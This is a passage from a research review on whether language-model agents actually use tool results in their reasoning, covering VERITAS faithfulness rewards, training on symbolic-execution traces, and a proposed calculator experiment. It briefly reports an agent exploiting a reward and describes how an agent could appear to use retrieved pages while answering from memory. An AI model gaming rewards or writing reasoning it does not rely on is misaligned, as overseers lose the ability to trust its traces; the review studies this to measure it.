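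Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, come closer to rewarding the links themselves. Their method, VERITAS, trains search agents and defines three kinds of faithfulness, one for each link in the trace. A search should follow from the reasoning before it, the next piece of reasoning should use what the search returned, and the answer should follow from the last piece of reasoning. The agents they tested already did well on the first of these, so they rewarded only the other two:

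$$R=R_{\text{answer}}+0.05\,R_{\text{use}}+0.02\,R_{\text{state}}$$

A 14-billion-parameter model trained on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's verdicts produces *R*<sub>use</sub>. *R*<sub>state</sub> comes from a much simpler check of whether the answer appears word for word in the last piece of reasoning.

All the agents below started from Qwen2.5-7B, and the figures are averages over seven sets of questions.

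| Training | Right answers | Reasoning uses the results | Answer appears in the last reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only (Search-R1) | 43.1% | 60.8% | 80.8% |
| Outcome and format rewards | 43.6% | 36.3% | 15.0% |
| VERITAS, reward for using results | 44.7% | 69.7% | 86.9% |
| VERITAS, reward for stating the answer | 43.9% | 65.2% | 86.5% |
| VERITAS, both rewards | 44.5% | 69.3% | 87.0% |

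In the second row, a reward for correct formatting left accuracy unchanged, but the agent often went straight from one search to the next without discussing what it had found. It seldom wrote its answer in its reasoning, so it must usually have taken the answer from the retrieved text or from memory. An agent can therefore depend on its tools while hardly using the reasoning it writes between calls.

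VERITAS improved both scores and slightly improved accuracy. The improvement in using results is less certain than it looks, because the same model provided the reward and measured the improvement. On the 2WikiMultiHopQA dataset, that score rose only from 34.9% to 35.4%. Applying the reward from the start of training raised the average to 76.6% but left accuracy at 43.3%, so Zhou and colleagues introduced it only after the first pass through the data. They attribute the lower accuracy to the agent exploiting the reward.

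An agent could still earn full marks by summarising the retrieved page and then answering from memory, provided the page gives the same answer. Replacing the page with one that gives a different answer would expose the shortcut.

### Training on recorded executions

A model can also be trained to predict recorded tool output, which other methods leave out of the loss. Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces*, did this with Soteria, a program that analyses C code by symbolic execution. It follows the paths through a program for all possible inputs at once and records the conditions under which something goes wrong. The researchers continued pretraining Qwen3-8B on 3,208 of these records, each ending in a proven bug. The model then had to judge, without any tool, whether each of 500 other C programs satisfied a property such as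 memory safety. Half of them did not.

| Share of violations that Qwen3-8B found | Answering directly | Writing a trace first |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.4% | 48.0% |
| After training | 56.7% | 67.3% |

Writing a trace didn't help the model find violations before training, but it added more than ten points afterward. Training on the underlying C files without the execution records made the model worse, so extra exposure to code doesn't explain the gain.

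We would expect this pattern if verified execution records taught the model to write steps that it then used. The evidence is indirect, because Bayer and colleagues measured accuracy and did not alter the model's traces. However, when the trained model wrote a trace, it correctly cleared 78.0% of the sound programs, compared with 90.7% for the original model answering directly. They found that this drop came entirely from responses that ran out of space before reaching an answer.

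### The comparison that is missing

No published experiment appears to have compared tool-call traces with unconstrained rationales on causal dependence while holding the task and model fixed. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues kept the models and problems fixed but judged the quality of the writing. Ma and colleagues trained the same models with and without tools but measured accuracy. Yang and colleagues intervened on the results, but they compared tools with information from the user rather than with steps the model wrote itself.

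Yang and colleagues also came closest to testing the effect of fine-tuning. They fine-tuned three models on successful search traces, including some in which the model had resisted a false result. Afterwards, adoption of false results rose from 68.8% to 78.6% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 67.2% to 71.6% for Gemma-4-31B, but fell from 83.1% to 78.6% for Qwen3-30B. Two of the three models therefore relied more on what the tool returned, despite the examples of resistance. All three also became less accurate when the results were correct. The study had no matching set of traces without tools.

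A direct comparison could use the pens problem in two conditions. In one, the model writes "12 × 3 = 36" itself, and in the other, a calculator returns 36. The experimenter changes 36 to 46 in both, lets the model continue and counts how often it answers 40. The earlier precautions about repairs and easy problems also apply. The experimenter would need to count repeated calls separately, because a model with a calculator can repeat the calculation and discover the change. To test the effect of training, the experimenter would repeat the comparison after fine-tuning the same model on each kind of trace.
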